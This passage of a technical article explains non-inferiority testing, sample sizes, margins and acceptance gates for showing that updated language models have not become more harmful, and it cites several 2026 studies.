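Many updates are made for reasons other than safety. A developer who makes a model cheaper to run needs to show that it hasn't become noticeably more harmful, but not that it has become safer. A non-significant result in a test of equal rates is not enough to rule out a noticeable increase in harmfulness.

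A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator fixes a margin ε, the largest acceptable increase in harm. The null hypothesis is that B is worse than A by at least ε (p_B ≥ p_A + ε). B passes only if the upper end of the 95% interval for p_B − p_A is below ε.

In the invented table from the beginning, with 10 harmful answers from A and 5 from B, the upper end of that interval is about +0.5 points. If the allowed margin is one point, B passes, even though the evaluator couldn't show that it was safer than A. With the rows swapped, the upper end is +2.5 points and B fails.

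If the true rates are both p, the number of queries per checkpoint for an 80% chance of passing is about

m = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / ε²

At p = 1%, a margin of one percentage point requires about 1,600 queries per checkpoint, half a point requires 6,200, and a quarter of a point requires 25,000. Sending each prompt to both checkpoints reduces these numbers if the answers are correlated.

The margin needs more thought for harm than for accuracy. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 percentage points for the share of programming tasks solved, and reports that its verdicts hold for margins from 2.6 to 3.1. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points for accuracy. If A gives harmful answers 1% of the time, a 3-point margin would allow B to give them nearly four times as often. Even the looser margins used for accuracy can require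 more data than researchers collect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation that would have needed 2,730 items to establish equivalence within 2 points, nearly three times the number it used.

For rare harm it may be better to set the margin as a ratio, for example by requiring B's rate to be less than 1.5 times A's. With an equal split and equal true rates, ruling out a 50% increase takes about 190 harmful answers in total, and ruling out a doubling takes about 65. The type of margin also determines which exact test the evaluator can use. When the split is fixed and the margin is an odds ratio, which is almost the same as a ratio of rates when harm is rare, conditioning on the total number of harmful answers still removes the unknown rate. Conditioning doesn't remove it when the margin is in percentage points, so the evaluator needs an unconditional test that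 takes the worst case over all pairs of rates at or beyond the margin.

Consistent judge errors shrink the measured gap between the checkpoints. In a test for improvement, this makes a real improvement harder to prove, but here it makes a regression easier to miss, which is more dangerous. With the error rates of the MLCommons judges, a real increase of one point would appear as 0.46 points, and with enough queries B would pass a test with a half-point margin. The evaluator can compensate by multiplying the margin by t − f, if the judge's error rates are known and the same for both checkpoints.

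### Acceptance gates

An acceptance gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether an update replaces the current model. Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds in a simulation with 32 test categories of 512 examples each. The new model was 2.2 points worse in one category, where the tolerance was 2 points, and better in all the others. A gate that accepted the new model unless harm was detected did so in 99.7% of runs, while a gate that required non-inferiority in every category accepted it in 2.6%.

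The first gate gets worse as categories are added. With only one category, it released the harmful model 92.7% of the time. Correcting for 32 tests means that each test needs stronger evidence to detect harm. The non-inferiority gate needs no such correction because the model has to pass every category. A model that is truly too harmful in one category can get through only if the test for that category wrongly passes it.

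However, the gate often rejects good updates. Zhang and colleagues also tried a cautious version of it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 3 points and 35 to 37 test images per digit. It rejected every proposed update, including some that were more accurate on average. A red team that wants separate assurance for 16 kinds of harm needs enough queries for each one.

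*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial gate for systems that look up documents before answering. By default, the gate approves a new version unless there is at least a 50% probability that its pass rate has fallen by more than 3 points. In simulated regressions, it approved 22.2% to 35.1% of the worse versions, while a naive gate approved 29.3% to 41.8%. But the default rule would still approve a version with a 40% chance of being unacceptably worse, which is too lenient for serious harms. The gate's validation requirement is more useful, because people must check the judge model on labelled examples from each new setting, and again whenever the model changes, before its scores can affect a decision.

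Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested a rule for accepting updates to conventional prediction models, including clinical ones. When every update that looked better on validation data was accepted, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates, depending on the collection of datasets, were false improvements, meaning that they did no better than the old model on data set aside from the start. BRIDGE chooses an update on two thirds of the data, judges it on the remaining third, and rotates the thirds. It accepts the update only if the lower bound on the gain exceeds a minimum, which cut the share of false improvements to between 0% and 1.7%. False improvements were most common among small apparent gains, making up 38% to 64% of the updates that seemed to gain half a point or less, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to gain more than two points.

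A gate that compares each version only with the one before can also let safety decline slowly. If each update may raise the harm rate by half a percentage point, ten updates could take it from 1% to 6% without any of them failing the gate. Comparing every new version with the same early checkpoint prevents this, provided that checkpoint was safe enough to release.
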